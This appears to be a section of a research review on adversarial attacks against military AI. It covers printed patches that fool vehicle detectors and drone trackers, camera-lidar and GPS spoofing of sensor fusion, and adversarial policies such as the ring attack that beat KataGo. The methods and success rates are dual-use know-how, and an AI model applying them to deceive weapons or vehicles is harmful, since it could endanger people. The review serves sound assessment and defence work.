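In Woo and Lee's on-screen tests, the detector scored 56 out of 100 on clean pictures. Computed patches in three layouts reduced this to 6, 7 and 11, while random patterns in the same layouts reduced it to 20, 27 and 40. The random pattern therefore accounted for more than half of the fall in two of the three layouts. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the computed patterns. Their figures for the detector's confidence fit that better, since computed patterns reduced it by 67 to 86 percent and random ones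 by 16 to 29 percent. Still, an attack may look much less effective when compared with a random pattern than with a clean picture.

Several other recent studies use a stand-in for the outdoors:

- *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes tests in a driving simulator, followed by "real-world" tests on model cars at 1:24 scale.
- *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100 percent success, but the researchers projected pictures onto 3D-printed scenes and photographed them with a phone held close to the projector's line of sight. They acknowledge that the number of test images was small.
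- *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents patterns closer to real military camouflage. Its authors "explicitly do not claim physical stealth", since they have yet to deal with printing, colour, folds in the fabric and human observers.

These methods are useful for comparing attacks cheaply, but they leave out many of the conditions that made the desert patches fail, such as dust, glare and a moving camera at an awkward height. *VFACamou* (2026) goes further, with patterned clothing meant to hide people from drones. It describes physical camouflage against drone reconnaissance as "highly challenging" but claims stable results across real changes of viewpoint, pose and light. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) also used patches printed for an overhead camera, but to test a defence.

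*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on the tracking step in drones that follow a person by camera. Such drones keep their distance by keeping the person at a constant size in the picture. The person carried a printed pattern that made the tracker follow too small an area, so the drone reacted as though the person were moving away and flew closer.

The researchers report success rates of up to 100 percent when the attacker has full knowledge of the tracking software. But for safety, someone carried the drone towards the target in these tests instead of flying it, stopping when the tracked area regained its original size. The runs began at seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, and one definition of success was ending up within 9 metres, so some runs met it before they began. Under the strictest definition, half a metre, the two patterns designed to keep working at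 close range succeeded every time, and the other four never did.

The researchers then flew three consumer drones ten times each, with no access to their software. One, which started 12 metres away, came within 9 metres in 60 percent of flights and within 6 metres in 30 percent, but never close enough to crash. The other two, which normally follow from about 2 metres, came close enough to crash in 60 and 80 percent of flights. With only ten flights per drone, an observed success rate of 60 percent is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 percent.

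Even so, this is the best evidence here that a printed pattern can mislead a finished product whose software the attacker has never seen. Xie and colleagues also measured what the aircraft did, not just a detector's score. It is less clear how much the result implies about weapons. The drones were close and were following a single person in ordinary daylight. The researchers also suspect that the two lightest drones lack a check on the tracker that more advanced models have, and a weapon may or may not include such a check.

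The table lists these tests. The percentages measure different things in different rows, so screen and field results can only be compared within a row.

| Study | Attacker's access | Viewing conditions | Trials | Effect on screen | Effect in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Lier and colleagues | Full knowledge, plus the video stream | Recorded video, 1,000 to 4,500 m | Seven vehicles not used to make the overlay | Score down 75–97% on average | Not tested |
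| Du and colleagues | Full knowledge | 40 and 60 m, sun and shade | Three cars, 5,783 frames with patches | Confidence down 71–88% | Confidence down 25–80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Full knowledge, and patches made for other models | Mostly 120 m, desert sun and dust | One vehicle, 22 video sequences | Score down 58–100% on the two usable detectors | No effect in any frame |
| Xie and colleagues, own drone | Full knowledge | Starts at 6 to 12 m, drone carried by hand | Seven starting distances for each pattern | 34–54% average success | 0–100%, depending on the goal |
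| Xie and colleagues, consumer drones | None | Starts at about 2 or 12 m, in flight | Ten flights on each of three drones | 4–13% average success on unfamiliar models | 0–80%, depending on the goal |

### Attacking a model that the attacker has not seen

An opponent without a copy of the weapon's software has to rely on an attack built for another model, which may not transfer. In on-screen tests by Xie and colleagues, the stronger patterns scored 54 percent on average against the models they were made for, and 4 percent against other models. A simpler version scored only 34 percent against the models it was made for but transferred better, scoring 13 percent against others. On the consumer drones, only one of the printed patterns worked. It was the one in which a person could most easily recognise something, so it may have worked partly as a decoy.

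Whether an attack designed for one model works on another seems to depend most on how similar the models are. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which attacks transferred better when the two models had similar designs, and better still when their training data overlapped more. In one of those experiments, black-box attacks did not transfer at all.

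Keeping a weapon's image recognition model secret is a partial defence, and its strength depends on how the model was built. If the builders adjusted a popular public model with a small set of their own pictures, an opponent can download the same public model. If they trained an unusual model on private data, the opponent has much less information to work with. The published figures mostly concern public models, so they may overstate how well an attack would transfer to a military one. But builders often reuse public models, so the figures may also be quite accurate.

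New targets and places are less of an obstacle. The TNO overlay worked on vehicles that were not used to design it. In the tracking study, patterns tested on screen against a new person in a new location still scored 34 percent. An attacker apparently needs a good copy of the software more than pictures of every vehicle or field.

### Decoys and altered outlines in war

The war in Ukraine, with its enormous use of drones, ought to provide the realistic test that these experiments lack, but it is hard to tell who or what was deceived. A wrecked dummy vehicle shows that somebody attacked it, but not that recognition software mistook it for a real one.

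If a first-person-view drone hits a decoy, the decoy has fooled the people who fly the drone and choose its target. Software may steer the last part of the flight, but it has worked correctly if it follows the object the pilot selected. A strike on a decoy is clearly a software error only if the software chose the target itself, and analysts still disagree about which drones have chosen their own targets in combat.

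The effect of nets, screens and added structures that alter a vehicle's outline is even harder to interpret. A drone that flies past a disguised vehicle may have failed to recognise it, but it may also have lost its radio link, or its pilot may have been looking for something else. Some structures are meant to stop a munition physically, not to confuse a pilot or detector. A surviving crew can report the miss but cannot know whether the detector recognised the vehicle.

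To attribute the error to software, an analyst would need the recorded images, the detector's output before anyone intervened, and a record of who chose the target. Both sides have good reason to keep such records secret, since the enemy could learn from them which disguises work. Without such records, claims that a decoy defeated an AI system in Ukraine deserve little weight, as do claims that decoys no longer work because software recognizes them.

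Armed forces take the possibility seriously. The Belgian Royal Military Academy's *AI – Resistant Camouflage* describes a €0.4 million project, running from 2023 to 2027, that will extend to thermal imaging in its third phase. *Evaluation Techniques for Modern Military Camouflage* (2025) argues that evaluators now have to consider detection by both people and AI. This is sensible, because a garish pattern might hide a vehicle from a model but make it easier for nearby soldiers to see.

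Few studies directly compare computed attacks with older methods of deception. Hartnett and colleagues argued that computed attacks deserve serious concern only if they work at least about as well as simple camouflage and decoys, but they did not test the simple methods. Xie and colleagues did test a simple baseline, an ordinary photograph of the target. On screen, the photograph scored 36 percent on average, against 54 percent for their computed patterns, and it did slightly better than the computed pattern on one of the four models. With a new person in a new place, the photograph fell to 13 percent and the computed patterns to 34 percent. Computing the pattern therefore helped most when the attacker could not prepare for the exact scene.

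### DARPA's statement, and what would settle the question

In March 2025, DARPA announced SABER, its programme to assess military AI systems by attacking them. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA noted that most demonstrations of such attacks were done in laboratory conditions, with researchers in control of the data. The programme's page, *SABER*, goes further, stating that the attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings".

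People who think the threat is exaggerated can fairly cite that sentence, and experiments published since do not disprove it for weapons. The consumer drone flights come closest, because they tested finished products outdoors, but a drone filming someone from a few metres away is hardly an operational military setting.

In the next sentence on the same page, however, DARPA concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", and it mentions as background that the ability to test deployed military systems is limited. The lack of demonstrated attacks is weak evidence that these systems are safe if few people have been able to attempt one. DARPA was also explaining why it wanted to fund a programme, and a successful attack on a military system might well stay classified.

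A field trial could settle much of the argument if it used a current military recognition system on a moving aircraft and followed the whole approach, from the distance at which the system searches to the last few metres. None of these studies tested a munition's final approach. The trial would compare bare vehicles with vehicles carrying computed patterns, random patterns of the same size or ordinary camouflage. Without the random patterns and ordinary camouflage, a success might only show that covering a vehicle makes it harder to recognise.

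The attackers would need different levels of access in different runs: none, a similar public model, and a copy of the real software. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) indicates that the programme will vary the information it gives its attackers in this way. Testers should count separate approaches rather than video frames, because thousands of nearly identical frames from three cars provide evidence about only three cars. They should also record whether the system lost the vehicle or chose the wrong one for long enough to change the engagement.

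If computed patterns worked better than ordinary camouflage even when the attacker had no access to the software, that would strongly support Danks's worry about opponents who control the surroundings. If they worked better only when the attacker had a copy of the software, the priority would be to keep it out of enemy hands and to change it if a copy were lost. If they never worked better, the RAND researchers would be right about where to spend money, at least for the attacks tested.

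## Does combining several sensors prevent deception?

Combining sensors makes deception harder if the sensors fail for different reasons. It helps much less if one object can mislead two of them, or if the software relies mostly on one sensor. Researchers who study self-driving cars have demonstrated both problems, usually on recorded or simulated data. The war in Ukraine has produced plenty of evidence about false and jammed satellite signals, but little about how well weapons with several sensors resist deception.

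### How the sensors work together

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings or of the machine's own position. A camera records colour and texture in fine detail but does not measure distance directly. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a cloud of points at accurate distances. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed well, even in fog or darkness, but its picture is coarse.

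Inertial sensors supplement satellite navigation by measuring acceleration and rotation. Software uses these measurements to calculate how far the machine has moved since its last known position. The sensors need no outside signal, so they are hard to deceive from a distance, but small errors build up quickly. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared makes the estimated position wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten.

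Software can combine raw signals before it looks for objects, or it can look for objects in each sensor's data and compare the lists. To estimate position, most designs use a Kalman filter. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, counted one in 14 of 18 recent conference papers on positioning for self-driving cars. The filter predicts the position from the inertial sensors, then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new reading from another source. In one dimension, the rule is:

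new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction), where *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and *R* is the variance of the reading. The filter usually also rejects readings that are too far from the prediction. One common test rejects a reading that differs from the prediction by more than 1.96 × √(*P* + *R*), which ordinary errors would cause only one time in twenty.

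If the prediction is typically wrong by 3 metres and the satellite reading by 4, the filter rejects any reading more than 9.8 metres from the prediction and moves its estimate 36 percent of the way towards any closer reading. If the prediction is typically wrong by 30 metres, the filter accepts readings up to about 59 metres away and moves 98 percent of the way towards them. It would therefore reject a false position 50 metres away in the first case, but move almost all the way to it in the second.

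Comparing sensors should expose a false signal because they measure different things. A false radar echo has no matching shape in the camera's picture, and a sudden jump in satellite position conflicts with the measured acceleration. The TNO video study gives this some support, since its overlay for visible light had almost no effect on infrared.

### When two sensors fail together

Suppose an opponent can deceive each of two sensors in one attempt in ten. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in one attempt in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). But if deceiving one sensor also deceives the other 80 percent of the time, both fail in eight attempts in a hundred (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08).

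A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes several sensors fail together. Suppose each of two sensors fails 10% of the time, and both fail together 8% of the time. If the system is deceived only when both fail, adding the second sensor reduces the risk from 10% to 8%, whereas a designer who assumed the failures were independent would expect 1%. Testing each sensor alone would not reveal the difference, because each still fails 10% of the time. An opponent who can choose the method of attack will also prefer one that affects both sensors.

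Whether the deception succeeds depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. The table gives the opponent's successes per hundred attempts, assuming that hiding a real object from a sensor is as easy as making the sensor detect one that isn't there.

| Software reports an object if | Hiding, independent failures | Hiding, linked failures | False object, independent failures | False object, linked failures |
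|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor detects it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both sensors detect it | 19 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Either sensor detects it | 1 | 8 | 19 | 12 |

A designer who worries most about striking the wrong thing would require both sensors to agree. That makes false targets rarer, but it also makes hiding easier than with one sensor, because the opponent can hide by deceiving either of the two. Neither this rule nor one that accepts a detection from either sensor gives the best protection against both errors.

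### Tests on self-driving systems

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested the assumption that at least one sensor will be right. With full knowledge of the perception software in two open-source driving systems, they computed altered shapes for small objects such as a traffic cone. They counted an attack as successful only when both the camera model and the lidar model missed the object, so no rule for combining the two models' detections could have recovered it.

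The researchers drew the objects digitally into 100 recorded road scenes. At least 91 percent of attempts succeeded for every combination of object and model pair, while similarly sized random changes to the cone succeeded in 8 percent. An object computed for one pair of models also worked on other pairs about 75 percent of the time.

Their physical tests were smaller. With a real lidar on a car, the software detected an ordinary box in 84 of 99 frames and the computed version in one of 108. The team then lost access to the car, so it tested camera and lidar together on a model road at about one-seventh scale. Both sensors missed the computed cone at 18 of 20 positions. They also missed it at 17 of 20 with a lidar model it was not designed for, but with that model the system missed even the ordinary cone at four positions.

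These combinations did not include radar. Whether radar would have helped depends on how the software uses it, as Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. They disturbed one sensor at a time in recorded driving data, without using any knowledge of the models' internals. Strong disturbances to the camera images lowered the scores of two object detectors by about a quarter, while the worst disturbance to the radar data lowered them by 4 and 8 percent. In a model that estimates distances, degrading the images raised the average error to about five times its normal size, while degrading the radar data raised it by at most 13 percent.

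This does not mean that radar is hard to deceive. Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first and keep only the radar readings that match. This filtering removes most false radar readings, but it would also remove a correct reading of an object that the camera model missed. The radar therefore adds detail about the objects the camera model found but does little to check the model's results.

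The loss of a quarter may understate the problem, because the researchers altered only the front camera's images in a data set recorded with six cameras. Under most of the strong disturbances, both detectors' scores levelled off at nearly the same value, which would make sense if detection had almost failed in front and continued normally elsewhere. However, the disturbances were blurring and optical distortion, so the results concern poor image quality more than images computed to deceive a detector.

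Lidar spoofing has a more mixed record. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, a 2019 paper, describes several failed untargeted attempts to create a false obstacle in a driving system. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine lidar units in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) and found that a more capable attacker could create false objects without exploiting any weakness in the detector. However, they could place a precisely chosen pattern of points on only one unit, an older model that nearly all earlier research had relied on.

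Newer units vary the timing of their pulses or mark them so that the receiver can recognise its own. These features stopped attacks that depended on predicting the pulses, but the researchers could still make real objects disappear from the data without knowing how the unit scanned. A unit that resists attacks that add false objects may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks that hide real ones.

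Jamming can reduce a lidar's data to near-random noise. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes earlier countermeasures as insufficient to prevent serious failures such as missing pedestrians. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the sensor's raw signal, which contains more information than the points calculated from it. Another approach checks whether objects move plausibly over time. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) reports preliminary results in which a prototype detected more than 98 percent of spoofing attacks.

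In the navigation study by Shen and colleagues, fusion usually worked well. They tested a commercial-grade filter that combined satellite navigation, inertial sensors and lidar matched to a map. The attacker controlled the satellite reading and could track the car's true position, but could not see the filter's internal workings. Even the most effective false signals moved the position estimate by less than 50 centimetres in 71 percent of cases, too little to take the car off the road.

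In a few cases, though, when the filter's position estimate was already uncertain, the false signal gained so much weight that the filter began to reject its genuine sources. In calculations using sensor recordings from six drives, an attack timed for such periods shifted the estimate enough that the car would have left the road at least 97 percent of the time and entered the wrong lane at least 91 percent of the time. Those figures come from the best-performing version of the attack on each drive. When the researchers had to choose the version in advance, the rates were 84 and 81 percent.

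Tests of combined sensors remain rare. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception in self-driving cars and classed only six as attacks on fusion, the step that combines sensor data. Most of the 48 used recorded data or simulation. Sixteen proposed fusion as a defence, but Khan and colleagues found that such proposals often lacked evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question.

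### What carries over from cars to weapons

The way a Kalman filter responds to uncertainty probably carries over to weapons, because many kinds of navigation system use the same mathematics. A weapon may also have fewer sources to check a false satellite position against. Khan and colleagues left drones out of their review partly because drones often use simpler combinations of sensors, relying heavily on satellite and inertial navigation or on how the ground moves in a camera's picture.

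The success rates that Shen and colleagues reported for attacks on cars do not apply to autonomous weapons. An error of a metre or two can put a car in the wrong lane, but it hardly matters to a weapon searching several square kilometres. Their attacker also had to know the car's position continuously, which is easier with a car on a road than with an aircraft that the opponent may not have noticed.

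Cao and colleagues' finding that one physical object can defeat two kinds of sensor is not limited to roads. Armies have long tried something similar with decoys that imitate both the shape and the heat of a real vehicle. But the objects in the study were small and stood within 35 metres of the sensors, and anyone could download the software they were tested against. The researchers avoided objects as large as cars because those are much harder to make. The study is good evidence that two sensors can share a weakness, but it provides very little evidence about how often an opponent could hide a tank.

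How much a weapon relies on its camera depends on its design. One built around radar or thermal imaging might rely on that sensor more than on the camera. Testers can find out which sensors matter most by disabling each in turn and measuring how much the result changes. If removing the radar barely changes the result, the radar provides little check on the other sensors.

Lidar spoofing probably depends most on the conditions of road driving, because the false light has to reach a small moving receiver and a car approaches along a predictable path at ground level. Many small drones do not carry lidar.

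Cars and weapons also differ in what they can safely do when their sensors disagree. A car can usually slow down or stop, while a weapon can break off the attack. Breaking off protects bystanders but may be what the opponent wanted.

### Satellite navigation in the war in Ukraine

The wartime evidence about munitions comes mostly from press accounts of unpublished government documents. TurDef's *U.S. weapons lose effectiveness against Russian jamming* summarizes a *Washington Post* report on a confidential Ukrainian evaluation of Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite navigation. According to the evaluation, the shells hit their targets more than half the time early in 2023, but Russian jamming reduced the rate to below 10 percent within months. *Russian Jamming Makes Some US Weapons Ineffective in Ukraine* cites a low of about 5 percent, which the *New York Times* reported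 from an internal Ukrainian document.

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, described a steeper fall in a statement he gave Congress as an outside expert in March 2024. He wrote that Excalibur's success rate fell from 70 percent to 6 percent in six weeks, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). All three accounts describe a large fall but differ on its starting point and speed. They may draw on the same Ukrainian data, so they should not count as three separate confirmations.

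The *Washington Post* report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, says that rockets fired from HIMARS launchers were also affected, and RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* says that leaked American documents point to a possible effect on guided bombs. Such munitions generally combine satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which could keep a munition flying towards its target, but apparently not always accurately enough to hit it.

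In May 2026 Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said that Russia had increased its GPS-spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad from three in early 2025 to 36, with a reach of up to 450 kilometres. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) notes that Russia denies accusations of interference. According to Grosswald's *Russian GPS-Spoofing Infrastructure in Kaliningrad Expands 12X*, the regulator used the positions that aircraft broadcast. These broadcasts are good evidence of where receivers go wrong, but probably weaker evidence of the exact number of antennas.

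Lithuania also said that Russia was using spoofing to steer Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace (Livingstone, 2026, *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*). One drone hit a Latvian oil depot on 7 May. A Romanian F-16 shot down another, believed to be Ukrainian, over Estonia on 19 May.

It is easier to establish that a drone strayed than why. Spoofing could have given it a false position, jamming could have left it with a drifting inertial estimate, or something on board could have broken. "Steer" also implies that someone chose where the drone went, which requires much more control than throwing it off course. Livingstone reports that interference increases when Ukrainian drones fly towards Russian targets, but this would also happen if Russia were protecting those targets and did not care where the drones ended up.

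On 4 November, Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) again described jamming and spoofing from Kaliningrad that affected Ukrainian drones' flight paths. A larger disruption followed around Stockholm, Gotland, Tallinn and Helsinki from 21 to 23 November. Swedish authorities called it exceptional but had no proof of which state was responsible, according to ForUA's *Росія могла влаштувати GPS-блокаду в Балтійському регіоні, щоб залякати сусідів* (2026).

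The news report *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) gives two competing explanations for the Stockholm interference. A Danish naval officer mostly blames Russia, while an analyst suspects a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off. If specialists cannot quickly agree on the source of interference that covered several countries, a weapon's crew may have little chance of working out why one drone was lost.

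These munitions and drones mostly fly to coordinates that a person has chosen, so an error in their estimated position usually makes them miss. An autonomous weapon may also use its estimated position to decide where it is allowed to search. In Ukraine, opponents have disrupted weapons' positioning over wide areas and for long periods, but there is no public case there of an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong target as a result.

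### Authenticated signals and navigation by camera

Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of their origin, and Shen and colleagues identify this as the basic reason spoofing works. An authenticated signal includes a code that only someone with the satellite operator's secret key can produce. The receiver checks this code and can discard forgeries that lack a valid one.

Authentication does not prevent jamming, which, according to the Ukrainian evaluation, caused Excalibur's misses. It confirms who created a signal but not that the signal arrived directly and on time, so the receiver still has to check the timing.

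Authenticating satellite signals creates a new dependence on cryptographic keys. If receivers hold secret keys, an army has to load and renew them, and protect them when weapons crash behind enemy lines. Other schemes store only public information in the receiver, which makes capture less serious, but the receiver needs current key data and sometimes an accurate clock. An army that uses another country's satellites may also depend on that country for the keys.

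Vision-based navigation does not use satellite signals, so radio jamming does not affect it directly. Software compares the camera's view with stored pictures or a map, or it measures how the ground moves between frames. But the camera needs a clear view and ground with recognisable features, so cloud, snow and open water make navigation difficult. Errors also accumulate when the software measures only movement, much as they do with inertial sensors.

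Map matching requires recent images, and shelling can change a town faster than anyone updates them. Shen and colleagues report similar weaknesses in lidar map matching, which performs less well in rain and fog and when the map is out of date.

In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false lidar points to corrupt position estimates in cities and indoors, where plentiful landmarks had often defeated earlier attacks. They also found that checking the lidar against the inertial sensors accurately detected the spoofing and reduced the error. This is encouraging for sensor fusion, but on a long flight the inertial estimate may become too imprecise to reveal the spoofing.

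A weapon that navigates by camera may use the same camera to recognise its target. Smoke or glare could then disrupt both tasks at once. A link of this kind raised the joint failure rate from one in a hundred to eight in a hundred. A separate camera pointing at the ground would help against glare or a dirty lens, but not in thick cloud.

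## Can an opponent exploit learned control policies?

Opponents can exploit learned control policies in games and simulators. Researchers have trained opponents that beat strong policies by provoking mistakes, without playing well themselves, and most attempts to fix the policies failed when researchers trained new opponents against the fixed versions. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this on a weapon. Attacking a weapon this way would be harder, mainly because the opponents in these experiments needed a great deal of practice against a copy of the software.

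### How a policy differs from a recogniser

A control policy's actions move the machine and so change the policy's next input, which means mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a policy has a 1 percent chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step. After 100 steps, it will have made one in about 63 percent of runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An image recogniser with the same error rate would still mislabel only 1 percent of pictures, because its answers do not affect which picture it receives next.

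A policy can recover from many mistakes, and learning by trial and error gives it practice at doing so. In this method, called reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts itself to get more of it. But it practises only in the situations that arise during training. In competitive games, its training opponents are often copies of itself, which is called self-play.

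An opponent can influence such a policy without touching its sensors or software, because the opponent's own movements are part of what the policy perceives. Researchers measure this weakness as exploitability. One simple version is the win rate of the best possible opponent against a fixed policy:

exploitability of policy *π* = the highest value, over all opponents *σ*, of P(*σ* beats *π*)

In an even game without draws, the best possible opponent wins at least 50 percent of the time against any policy, since it could use a copy of that policy. Nobody can check every opponent in a complicated game, so researchers train an attacker and report how often it wins, which gives only a minimum for how often the best opponent would win. If the attack fails, the policy may be strong, or the researchers may have trained a poor attacker.

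### From altered screens to odd behaviour

The first experiments altered the policy's input. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained policies to play four Atari video games and then changed the screen images. When they had full knowledge of a policy, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 often cut its score by half or more. Attacks computed on a substitute policy did less damage, especially if the substitute was trained by a different method, but they still lowered scores considerably in most games.

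An ordinary 8-bit image records brightness in steps of about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so rounding would erase a change of 0.001. An attacker would therefore have to make the smallest changes digitally, inside the machine.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested an attacker that could only move its own body. In one simulated game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 percent of the time. A blocker trained as the attacker won 86 percent without ever standing up. It lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid this attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of games. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1 percent, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the result.

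The attacker could play unlimited games against a frozen copy of the runner but could not inspect its internal workings. The attacker trained for less than 3 percent as many steps as the runner had. Retraining the runner cut this attacker's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent, but new attackers trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first. These new attackers won by physically tripping the runner, which suggests that retraining had made it harder to confuse.

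### Superhuman Go programs

Those humanoid policies were not very capable, so their weakness might have disappeared with better training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They had gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights.

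KataGo combines its network with a search through possible continuations before each move. More search, measured in "visits", usually means stronger play. The first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into ending the game too early. The researchers added a fixed rule against this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second attacker, which won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level well beyond the best human players.

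The second attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker lost to human amateurs, even though it beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals.

More search helped KataGo, but at ten million visits it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. That much search takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, more time than a weapon in flight has.

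KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the ring attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that repair and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other used a different type of neural network, in case the original type had caused the weakness. The table includes a further figure from their summary, *Beyond the Board*.

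| Repair | Earlier attacker's wins after the repair | New attacker's wins after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained runner (Gleave and colleagues) | About 10%, down from 87% | At least as many as before the repair |
| Fixed rule against ending early (Wang and colleagues) | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Training on examples of the attack, December 2023 version (Tseng and colleagues) | None | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
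| Nine rounds of attack and defence (Tseng and colleagues) | A few percent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Different type of network (Tseng and colleagues) | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

New attackers overcame every repair. Even win rates of 27 or 42 percent are high for attackers that play Go badly and should win almost no games against a superhuman program. Most of them used variants of the same ring attack, with differences a human player would find minor. After the developer added still more examples, another attacker won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

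The repairs did make attacks require more computation, and some attacks worked only against limited search. One attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81 percent of games when the defender used 512 visits, but in only 4 percent when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping any one fixed attack took little computation, so they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

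### What researchers have found since 2025

Both Go studies suggested that training against a varied population of opponents might produce more robust policies than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of such methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. The methods worked better than training a policy alone, but a newly trained attacker eventually won more than half its games against policies from every method tested. Against policies from one method, it won 91 to 96 percent of games, depending on which side it played.

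*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks by third parties rather than direct opponents, including in the strategy game StarCraft II. Simple retraining did not defend well against these attacks. An existing defence worked with one attacker and one defender if the defender already knew about the attacker, but it failed when the attackers retrained. Battlefields contain many parties, so a defence designed for a single opponent may leave many threats unaddressed.

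*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) studies systems closer to working robots. Attackers and defenders took turns revising their programs over eight generations, once with driving software in a simulator and once with a simulated walking robot. The defenders partly recovered, but some failures persisted, and in the driving run the attackers eventually began targeting a new defence itself. There was only one run per robot, so it is hard to know how much of this would happen again.

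Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It does not produce a list of detected objects that other software could check before the robot acts. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute adversarial patches without knowing the model's overall design or which robot arm it controls. As a defense, it proposes retraining the part of the model that processes images. According to *RobustVLA* (2025), these models remain vulnerable to disturbances in their images, movements, surroundings and instructions, and work on making them robust is still "limited in scope". Fixing one weakness can leave another, as the subtitle of *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) indicates: "When Illumination Robustness Leaves VLA Models Blind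 to Color".

Most of this work concerns robots that handle objects. Putting a patch in front of a camera is closer to the evasion attacks on image recognition than to the Go attacks. The work matters for weapons if their builders adopt the same design. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report that neural networks now frequently supplement or replace conventional controllers in autonomous systems, but a weapon that steers by fixed rules has no learned policy to exploit.

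### Would the attacks carry over from games to weapons?

The attackers that beat the humanoids and KataGo all practised against a copy of their victim. To do the same against a weapon, an opponent would need its software, or something very like it, and a simulator that reproduced how the weapon senses and moves. Go is unusually convenient because the practice game is identical to the real one. The attacker trained against KataGo did much worse against two other superhuman programs it had not practised against, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

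People applied the attack to other Go systems more successfully than the attacking program did. A Go expert on Wang's team studied that program's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else in more than 90 percent of games. Other players later used the method against several other programs. An opponent might therefore need only one captured copy of a control policy to find a weakness that many people could then exploit, at least if the weakness is simple enough to learn.

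The number of attempts an attacker can make depends heavily on its access to the system. Training the attacker that used the ring of stones took the equivalent of about six years on one graphics processor, and it lost a great many games along the way. No army could learn that way in combat, where each loss would mean a destroyed vehicle. With a working copy of the system, though, nearly all the failures happen in simulation. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it. Freezing prevents untested changes, but it also gives an attacker a fixed target to practise on.

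Physical limits favour the defender more clearly. A Go player may place a stone on almost any empty point, whereas an aircraft has to stay in the air and cannot change direction instantly. Gleave and colleagues saw the effect of such a limit in simulated sumo wrestling, where an attacker that fell over lost immediately. Against two of the three humanoid wrestlers, the attackers won 62 and 45 percent of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. They did much worse in a version with four-legged robots, where they had fewer joint positions to manipulate.

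On a battlefield, a manoeuvre that confuses one learned policy may also make a vehicle an easy target for a human crew or a different weapon, much as the Go attackers lost to amateurs. An opponent facing a mixed force would have to find behaviour that fools the policy and is still safe against everything else in that force.

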